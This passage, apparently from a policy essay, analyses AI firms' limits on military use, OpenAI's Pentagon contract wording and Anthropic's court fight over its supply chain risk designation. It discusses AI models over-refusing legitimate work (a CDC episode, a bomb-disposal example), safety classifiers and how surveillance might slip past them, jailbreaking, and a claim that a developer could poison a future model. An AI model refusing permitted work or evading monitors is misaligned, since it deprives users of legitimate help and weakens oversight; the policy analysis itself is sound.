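The groups show convincingly that an officer's approval isn't enough by itself, but their evidence about what American officers do is weaker. The accounts of checks lasting seconds come from Gaza. For Iran, the groups rely on press reports about the speed of the campaign and on an expert who said that people now have less time to evaluate a recommendation. They put the dead at more than 3,600 by early April, over 1,700 of them civilians, and suggest that the toll "may reflect" Claude's errors. Readers can't tell from the total how many people died because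 of a software error, since outdated records and deliberate choices of target also cause civilian deaths.

They also cite simulated war games in which leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, used nuclear weapons 95% of the time. This result is worrying for operational planning, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can tell a missile launcher from a lorry.

Checking targets wouldn't necessarily cancel out the time that software saves. Software could search hours of video and find a launcher within minutes, leaving an officer the rest of the day to study it. Commanders can use the saved time to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets, and the Pentagon's AI strategy, with its slogan "speed wins", favours the second. The groups also point out that Defense Secretary Hegseth has called rules of engagement "stupid". These are reasons to expect hurried checks,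 but they don't prove that every quick approval is illegal, since an officer who sees a tank column in open desert may need only seconds to judge it correctly.

Anthropic's public position answers part of this criticism. Amodei says the Pentagon makes military decisions, and according to the complaint, the usage policy gives the company no power to second-guess them. The Pentagon says its operations must already obey the law. The groups agree that the law applies and ask the court to say so explicitly. But if a company can refuse to supply a weapon because the model is unreliable, it can also refuse to supply a targeting tool if it has reason to think nobody will check the results. To meet the groups' objection, a supplier would need a rule about how much time and evidence an officer has for each target, and neither of Anthropic's red lines covers this.

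## Whether AI companies may and can limit military use

If a company wrote such a rule into its terms, officials would object that a private firm shouldn't decide how an elected government fights. Sceptics would add that the firm couldn't find out whether anyone obeyed the rule. Either objection could be right without the other, since a company may have the right to set a limit but no way to enforce it.

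### Who decides how force is used

The Pentagon argues that a supplier able to forbid a lawful military operation would hold a power that the public never gave it and can't take away. Voters elect the president and the Congress that passes laws on the use of force, and judges hear cases under those laws, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. The Pentagon also worries that a developer could switch off its model halfway through an operation planned around it. The procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed that risk (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026).

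OpenAI agrees with much of this. In the national security principles it released in July 2026, OpenAI argues that accountable democratic institutions, not a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

Defenders of company limits reply that a seller may choose its terms. A firm that declines to supply a targeting tool hasn't taken command of anything, and the army can buy from a competitor or build its own. This argument is strongest before anyone signs a contract. It is weaker once troops rely on a product, because withdrawing it then affects operations, and it is also weaker if only a few firms can make the product. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers"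 to keep it if Anthropic told them to stop using it. Such dependence gives the Pentagon a better reason to fear a supplier's veto, and may also leave a company unable to refuse when it wants to.

Amodei also replies that the law lags behind the technology. In Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, makes the same point about data that agencies buy from brokers. The main rules on autonomous weapons are the Pentagon's own, so letting the law decide comes close to letting the Pentagon decide. Congress should fill any gaps, as a defender of the Pentagon could say, but that doesn't oblige a company to help exploit them in the meantime.

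Some uses could also damage the elections from which a government gets its authority. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, made this point in a personal capacity in the LessWrong discussion of his essay *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He saw an elected government doing something he disagreed with, even waging war, as very different from a government using his system to undermine democracy and stay in power. This distinction gives a company a principled reason to defer to the government on war while refusing to help it watch its own citizens. A reader from outside the United States objected that Barak was helping the US government do whatever it wanted to people like them.

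Tillipman objects to putting the rules in contracts at all. A contract binds only its signatories, who can negotiate and amend it without public debate, so the democratic argument counts against the Pentagon's private deals as well as the suppliers' limits. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* reaches a similar conclusion, that Congress should set rules for all government use of AI, whoever makes the model. Until it does, the Pentagon has a strong case against a supplier that tries to direct operations or withdraws a product during one, but a much weaker case that a company must sell for every legal purpose.

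### How the companies' policies changed

Company limits on military use have mostly loosened since 2018. That year, after employees protested Project Maven, Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and ruled out some surveillance. It removed these promises in February 2025. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when it deleted the phrase from its policy. In 2024, Anthropic introduced its exceptions for selected government customers, such as the one for foreign intelligence analysis.

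In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents about the deals, which the outlet sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join it in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called the risk forecasting a conflict of interest and said the public needs independent assessments.

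Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced plans to put xAI's model, Grok, on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano see this initiative as a change in who makes military decisions. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for a Pentagon platform with 3 million users. After Anthropic refused to give up its two red lines, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to supply their models for classified networks.

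The companies needed no outside approval for any of these changes, so a published policy is much weaker evidence of what a company will do in two years than of what it will do now. Competition also makes strict policies harder to keep. Altman told his staff to expect at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

### "Any lawful use" as a contract term

Hegseth made the Pentagon's view of authority a purchasing rule in an AI strategy memo issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). The department's contracts for AI services had to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. He also wanted models without "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a passage quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. Tillipman thinks it is reasonable to read this as covering technical safeguards too. A model trained to refuse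 certain lawful requests hinders an officer just as much as a contract clause would.

The term "any lawful use" replaces the supplier's list of forbidden uses with whatever limits the law sets. Those limits change when the law does, and they may also change when the Pentagon rewrites its own policies. The government also decides, at the moment of use, what the law allows. Suppose an agency wants to run a model over purchased phone-location records to work out who attended a protest. The supplier's lawyers think recent Supreme Court rulings forbid this, while the agency's lawyers think the rulings don't apply to purchases. Under this term, the agency can go ahead with the search, and the supplier can complain afterwards.

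### The wording of OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Altman later admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed". OpenAI published extracts from the agreement on 28 February and added new language on 2 March, after a public backlash that included an open letter from OpenAI and Google staff. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) contains the extracts and the company's explanation.

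OpenAI said it had three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. But Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Jeremy Lewin, a senior Trump administration official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic was offered and rejected. If he is right, OpenAI's original terms were no stricter than the ones Anthropic had found too weak.

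The published text begins by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". Most of the limits that follow repeat existing rules. OpenAI's models are barred from controlling autonomous weapons by themselves only if a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy already requires human control. The clause on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already need a human's approval. The sentences on intelligence work require compliance with the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and with several surveillance laws that the Pentagon has to obey anyway. They also rule out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but the government could describe almost any programme as having some constraint.

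The anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, made the best-known case against this wording. The writers argued that the law permits autonomous weapons and much bulk analysis of Americans' data, so a contract that permits whatever is lawful can't prohibit either. They listed questions for journalists and employees to ask OpenAI, including whether its models would help analyse purchased data in bulk and whether the agreement excluded the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon.

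The amendment of 2 March answers both questions, at least on paper. It provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and that this covers deliberate monitoring with commercially acquired personal data. The coverage of commercial data is the clearest addition to existing law in the published text, because agencies maintain that they may buy and analyse such data without a warrant. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, won't use the company's services without a new agreement. No law requires that either, but OpenAI did not publish a clause containing the assurance.

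Tillipman finds two weak points in the new language. It opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could read as banning only what the law already bans. The word "intentionally" is also open to dispute. An analyst might ask a model to map a foreign smuggling network and get back the movements of 200 Americans who had phoned its members. The Pentagon could say that nobody intended to watch the Americans, and the published text doesn't define surveillance in a way that would settle the dispute.

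The parties may also disagree about which version of the law applies. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes won't loosen the limits. The legal expert consulted by the Astral Codex Ten writers was very sceptical of this. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, point out that the phrase "consistent with applicable law" has no date attached. The only date in the published passage is that of the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing. The limit on directing weapons refers simply to "Department policy". So if the review of the directive that the White House ordered in 2026 weakens the rules, OpenAI can argue that the old testing requirements still bind the Pentagon, but it has a poorer argument that the old rules on human control do.

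### What a supplier can see on a classified network

To enforce any of these limits, a supplier first has to detect a breach. Classified networks are closed to the public internet, and using one requires a security clearance and an approved reason, so the staff who look for misuse of an ordinary chatbot can't simply log in and read what soldiers have asked. The supplier knows which version of its model it delivered and how that version behaved in tests. Anything more it learns depends on what the government lets the supplier's cleared staff see or its monitoring software record.

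Some customers also require "zero data retention", meaning the supplier keeps no record of requests and answers. Critics on LessWrong assumed the OpenAI deal worked this way, and Barak didn't dispute it. If soldiers use the model through another company's platform, as they did with Claude through Palantir, the developer may be even further removed from them.

Even complete records of the requests might not reveal their purpose. A request to compare two lists of vehicles looks the same whether the vehicles belong to an enemy brigade or to people who attended a rally. The supplier may also never learn what the military did with the results. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the US military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike on the Iranian girls' school, he said he didn't know.

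In February, OpenAI said that its technical arrangements would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, but in its July principles it acknowledged that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments. Both statements could be true if they refer to different deployments, but the July wording makes the February promise harder to rely on in the most secretive settings.

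### How a supplier can enforce a limit

A usage policy by itself works only if the customer chooses to comply. It binds the government only if a contract incorporates it, and a developer whose model runs inside Palantir's platform may depend on Palantir's contract to include it. OpenAI criticised rivals for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work.

If the government breaks a contract clause, the supplier can go to court, but usually only after the harm has occurred. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company that disputes the government's actions must normally keep working and claim money later. The Pentagon often buys AI through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside those rules, so a supplier has only the rights it negotiated. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command*, counts the 2025 awards to OpenAI and Anthropic among these agreements and reports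 that they don't have to appear in the government's public spending database. The classified deal is probably one too, since The Intercept obtained it as an amendment to OpenAI's earlier contract.

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, but by then the forbidden use would already have happened. One LessWrong reader asked whether OpenAI would dare to terminate if it had a 50% chance, or even a 20% chance, of losing in court, since it might owe very large damages if it lost. Vague wording makes terminating riskier for the supplier, while the government can carry on as before.

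Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which stops a use before it happens. But the model has only the information the user gives it. Barak gives the example of a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each AI agent might be law-abiding and still be unable to tell such an audit from an ordinary one, because it has no access to the news and no colleague to ask why this person's name came up. Users can also try to "jailbreak" a model by wording a request so that its training doesn't catch it. Refusals also hinder legitimate work, as when a model won't discuss explosives with a bomb-disposal officer.

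The Pentagon evidently wanted OpenAI to supply AI that refused fewer requests. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports finding a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in contract papers that the government released. OpenAI says that the document was the Pentagon's draft, that it rejected the clause and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, but retracted this a few hours later. The request for the papers had covered only final contracts, and the document wasn't marked as a draft. Both sides now deny that the clause took effect, so the papers are better evidence of what the Pentagon asked for than of what OpenAI agreed to.

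Classifiers are separate programs that read a model's inputs or outputs and flag or block any that look forbidden. Barak thinks they are well suited to catching mass surveillance, because the user has to get past them again and again. If a classifier caught only 1% of surveillance requests, each independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 requests would all escape would be 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000.

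The calculation fails if the requests all escape detection for the same reason. If a classifier can't tell one surveillance request from ordinary data analysis, it probably can't tell the next thousand either. A reader made roughly this objection to Barak, who agreed that detecting surveillance would need different methods from those used for biological weapons and hacking. A supplier could look for suspicious patterns across many requests, but that is hard if it keeps no records of them. A legal problem remains even if the classifier works. OpenAI says it has full control over its "safety stack", meaning the classifiers and other safeguards around the model, but the contract allows all lawful uses. Tillipman asks which provision takes precedence when the safety stack blocks something lawful. This isn't clear from the published extracts, and the Astral Codex Ten writers thought OpenAI's red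 lines could hold only if it was allowed to block some lawful uses.

Cloud-only deployment keeps the model on central servers instead of on a drone or a soldier's laptop. The supplier can then update its safeguards, and the model can't guide a weapon that has lost its connection. OpenAI said publicly that this rules out powering fully autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten objected that software in a data centre could steer a drone by radio link, as a human pilot does. Barak thought this use was never realistic, because armies want autonomous drones mainly to withstand jamming and a general-purpose model is a poor fit for the job. He is probably right about drones on a contested front, but the cloud requirement doesn't forbid the use. It also doesn't limit decision support, because a model can rank targets from a data centre.

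OpenAI is also sending engineers with security clearances. The contract allows it to place them in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations. They may notice misuse that software would miss, but their job is to help the military use the product, and the military decides which rooms they enter. Astral Codex Ten consulted an expert who doubted that the engineers would be meaningfully involved in sensitive work. An engineer who saw a breach might also be unable to describe it to colleagues without clearances, let alone to the press.

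An audit examines records after the event, so it can't prevent the first misuse, though it may deter later ones. Its value depends on who holds the records. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, brought in a clause on 19 October 2026 that requires contractors' language models to keep an administrative trail of the steps they record. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the purpose is to let the government oversee the system. An honest inspector general could use such a trail, but it wouldn't help a supplier that suspected its customer of misuse. OpenAI's contract has a section titled "System Oversight", which might explain what the company can check, but the government blacked out the whole section. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it had received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their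 classified-network contracts, so the missing section doesn't show that the two companies have no oversight.

Instruments such as refusals and classifiers work in time, but Hegseth treats them as obstacles in his memo. The Pentagon more easily tolerates contract clauses, which mostly take effect too late.

### Barak's defence of the agreement

In his essay, also published on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak says he would prefer AI companies to work on science and medicine before weapons or spying, and a company other than his own to do the military work. But he thinks the publicity around the deal gave the industry a chance to treat AI-enabled repression as a catastrophic risk. Companies already test whether their models can help make biological weapons. He wants them to develop similar tests for mass surveillance and selective prosecution, and to tell the public at least how they run the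 tests.

He thinks critics paid too much attention to the legal wording. He thinks the contract matters as a shared understanding of what the models will and won't do, and that the real test will be the safeguards OpenAI builds. He was glad that the company would start with less sensitive work and leave out the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for now. He also accepted that the models might one day help people select targets, but said OpenAI mustn't allow this without very extensive testing.

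Readers questioned whether the Pentagon would honour a shared understanding, given how it had treated Anthropic. One compared the contract to a lease, where both sides may understand that the landlord will fix the dishwasher, but the tenant needs written terms if the landlord doesn't. Barak thought the agreement was very unlikely to end up in court, and that a lawsuit over mass surveillance would at least expose the surveillance. Another reader asked him to suppose that the Pentagon did plan lawful mass surveillance with OpenAI's models, and thought it a big stretch to be even 50% confident that OpenAI could prevent it.

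Barak's proposal to measure these risks is good, and OpenAI could do much of this measurement outside classified networks by testing whether its classifiers recognise surveillance that volunteers have disguised as routine analysis. The tests would show what the safeguards can do, but not how well they work against a customer who knows them and controls the network. Barak also overstated the contract when he wrote that it prohibits using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons, which is broader than the published clause. When a reader asked whether OpenAI had added a new prohibition, he said he had nothing to add to the company's post.

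### The July principles and the record by late 2026

OpenAI replaced its short list of red lines with a fuller statement in July. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company says the new principles cover its existing Pentagon work and are consistent with the earlier restrictions. It also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

The principles' limits on surveillance are broader than the contract's in one respect, because they protect everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including foreign visitors. But they reject only "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so they might allow a programme that officials had authorised and limited in some way.

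The principles are looser on weapons than OpenAI's February slogan, which promised "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Under the principles, "appropriate human judgment does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must decide what type of target a system may engage, where and for how long. A drone that hunts tanks in a marked area for two hours, choosing each tank itself, could meet that standard, although it would be a fully autonomous weapon. The principles also don't rule out targeting work in general, though OpenAI promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate large parts of it.

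Very little is known about whether the Pentagon has kept to the agreement. Barak said in March that OpenAI wasn't helping with the war in Iran because its classified deployment hadn't started. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work on 31 August, after months of security testing. In September, an OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late November, repeats the company's stated restrictions and reports that a former deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary leads OpenAI's national security strategy work.

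None of these accounts includes a confirmed breach or an independent audit. A breach on a classified network would probably stay secret, so the lack of reported breaches is weak evidence of compliance. An inspector general or a congressional committee with cleared staff could examine the records, and OpenAI says in its principles that officials with that kind of authority and access should do so.

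## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic kept its two red lines in February 2026 and lost the Pentagon as a customer. President Trump also ordered every other federal agency to stop using the company's products. Two courts then reached opposite results on two versions of the same designation. The most detailed account of these events is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

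### From contract to ultimatum

Until autumn 2025 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic's terms already ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not record these limits as a security risk before awarding the company a $200 million agreement in July 2025, or for seven months afterwards.

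The dispute began when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree.

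Michael later told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. He took this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. His account is some of the Pentagon's best evidence that the limits could hinder a commander, since an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Lin described what Anthropic had said as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that it had asked for any other say in operations.

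On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

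Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, because the first would have treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Hegseth could have believed both that the armed forces needed Claude and that they couldn't rely on Anthropic. But if he meant the designation mainly as pressure to sign, he was using it for a purpose the law doesn't mention.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers'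 emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this ban. Several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, began to stop using Claude within days of Trump's order.

### Two designations and two lawsuits

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives executive agencies a similar power over contractors and subcontractors, though its definition of the risk is worded differently.

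Michael had set out the reasons in a four-page memo the day before. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Pentagon would be running a black box controlled by a hostile party. He also wrote that the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet in a 4 March email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, he wrote, "I think we are very close here."

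Anthropic received formal notice that day. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the notice was much narrower than Hegseth's post and covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during a transition. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked message to staff, in which he had called the safeguards in OpenAI's rival agreement "safety theater".

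Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the 2018 act go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic brought its other claims before Lin in San Francisco.

The two courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" behind the designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act but agreed to hear the case quickly. MeriTalk quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains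 vital AI in wartime. In the meantime, Anthropic could work for civilian agencies, but contractors couldn't use Claude on Pentagon contracts.

### The California ruling

Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had openly told its customer what it wouldn't agree to, and she didn't think stubborn bargaining made a company an adversary of the United States.

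By then the government had dropped the most alarming claim in Michael's memo. Anthropic had given undisputed evidence that a deployed Claude model doesn't change, and that the company can't see the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before use. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could do the same with an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model.

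She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work. He sent six identical notices to congressional committees without this explanation, and Congress didn't ask for more information.

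The most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

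The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. The 24 February meeting supports this, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused and made it depend on a contract term. Lin answered that Hegseth had made the threat only after weeks of press coverage. The limits had also been in force for two years without anyone calling them a risk, and the fear of a poisoned model would have remained even if Anthropic had signed. Michael's memo is the strongest evidence for Lin's view, because he listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation.

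Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, especially as the company could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models. She decided to block the measures permanently. Her ruling doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she stressed that the department can choose its own suppliers.

### Training as a supply chain risk

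On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that someone can manipulate a product in this sense without meaning any harm, which let them distinguish Lin's decision without rejecting it. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority didn't dispute that Section 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had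 none.

The majority then treated Anthropic's training of Claude as a source of the risk. A model learns what to refuse before the customer receives it. If an officer asks for a plan to destroy an ammunition depot, and the wording resembles the bomb-making requests the model was trained to refuse, the model may refuse the officer too, even though nobody at the company has touched it since delivery. The officer can't remove the refusal by changing a setting, and a replacement model takes time to train and test. So the majority could accept that Anthropic had no access to deployed models and still find that it influenced what they did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges also relied on the company's theoretical ability to supply updates.

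Testing reduces this risk but can't remove it. If a model answers all 1,000 typical requests in a test, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100,000 requests during a campaign would produce about 300 refusals. A commander who needs an answer also has little reason to care whether the model refused because of malice or careful safety training.

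The evidence that Claude's refusals had caused trouble was thin. According to Steptoe, the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was probably the episode Lin describes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. Claude refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode shows that safety training can block legitimate government work, but it is much weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which was built for customers with different needs. Stanciuc reports that the restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once, but neither she nor Steptoe describes a refusal during a military operation.

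The other piece of evidence was what Anthropic's staff had said. In Steptoe's account of the opinion, Anthropic had asserted that a possible Pentagon operation would breach its terms. Lin describes what seems to be the same incident as a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. The record before her contained no explanation of the executive's concern, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Michael himself had written in his memo that the terms "clearly permitted" the use. The staff evidence supports a fear that the company might object to some later operation, but it has nothing to do with how Anthropic trains Claude.

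The majority didn't need stronger evidence because they asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and they resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour on national security grounds. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

They also disagreed with Lin about speech and procedure. They accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected but found that Hegseth had acted because of the contract term. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which is critical of the ruling, they nevertheless counted the company's doubts about the government's "AI-first" strategy as evidence of risk. That is awkward, because it uses the company's opinions to justify a measure that supposedly had nothing to do with them. They thought the outbreak of war with Iran excused the lack of advance notice, which in their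 view did no harm because Anthropic's later response hadn't changed Hegseth's mind.

### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H.W. Bush appointee, dissented. At the hearing on 19 May, she had already spoken of Hegseth's "spectacular overreach", Law & Crime reported. In her view, the 2018 act requires the same kind of malicious intent as Section 3252, so Hegseth had no power to use the act against Anthropic.

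Her disagreement with the majority depends on how to read the words "otherwise manipulate". Sabotage is deliberate, and the next item in the list contains the word "maliciously". Lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind, which would limit "manipulate" to hostile tampering. But Congress put "maliciously" before only one item, and a company might extract data for profit without wishing anyone harm. The change from "an adversary" to "any person" also supports the majority, though it more clearly widens who can pose a risk than which acts are covered.

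The dissent has the better reading of "manipulate" as it applies to training. People normally manipulate something that already exists, as when a spy alters a finished program. A language model gets its abilities from training, and there was no earlier Claude that Anthropic corrupted by teaching it to refuse. If all training that shapes a model's answers is manipulation, then every developer manipulates every model it sells, and the word no longer identifies a particular danger.

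The Pentagon also had a simpler way to avoid refusals. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). In the California case, the Pentagon answered that ordinary purchasing rules wouldn't deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This concern is fair, because Claude had mostly reached soldiers through other companies' platforms. But Michael hadn't mentioned it in his memo, and Lin pointed to existing rules that let the government keep out unsuitable subcontractors.

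### What the ruling means for other suppliers

OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning could apply to them. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can count as manipulation if they might deny the government a function it wants. Unlike Anthropic, these companies accepted the Pentagon's contract terms, but their models can still refuse requests, and a later secretary could cite those refusals if the relationship went bad.

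The ruling doesn't make every cautious model a supply chain risk. A secretary still has to make a formal finding, and the record before the judges included a failed negotiation, an argument about an operation and a war that had just begun. A court might find it unreasonable to exclude a supplier because its model refused one trivial request. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer nonetheless asks whether a logistics firm could become a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company by threatening to cut off service over unpaid bills. The trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), also objects to the uncertainty for contractors.

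Suppliers can lower the risk by building separate government models, measuring how often those models refuse realistic military requests, and agreeing with the customer which refusals should stay. But a supplier that fears exclusion may remove refusals that protect the public. Forethought, the non-profit that studied AI-enabled coups, wants developers to train models to refuse to help with coups. An administration planning to seize power could describe that training as a threat to its operations, and under the majority's reading the developer would have little protection unless a court found the description unreasonable.

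Supporters of the designation worry more about the supplier's power. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor becoming essential to military operations while keeping control over lawful uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to settle the terms before it depends on a product, but a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic under an emergency power, because the Pentagon had accepted the company's limits before it came to rely on Claude.

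### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic also lost its place in other companies' Pentagon work. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and Mondaq later gave 30 September as the deadline for ending all related activities. A spokesperson has since told MeriTalk that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

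Michael was less categorical on CNBC on 20 November. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it wasn't using it for "war activities", supply chain activities or the things Anthropic refused to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That may not rule out some office work. He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. This is hard to reconcile with the record in California, where Anthropic had agreed to drop nearly everything except its two red lines.

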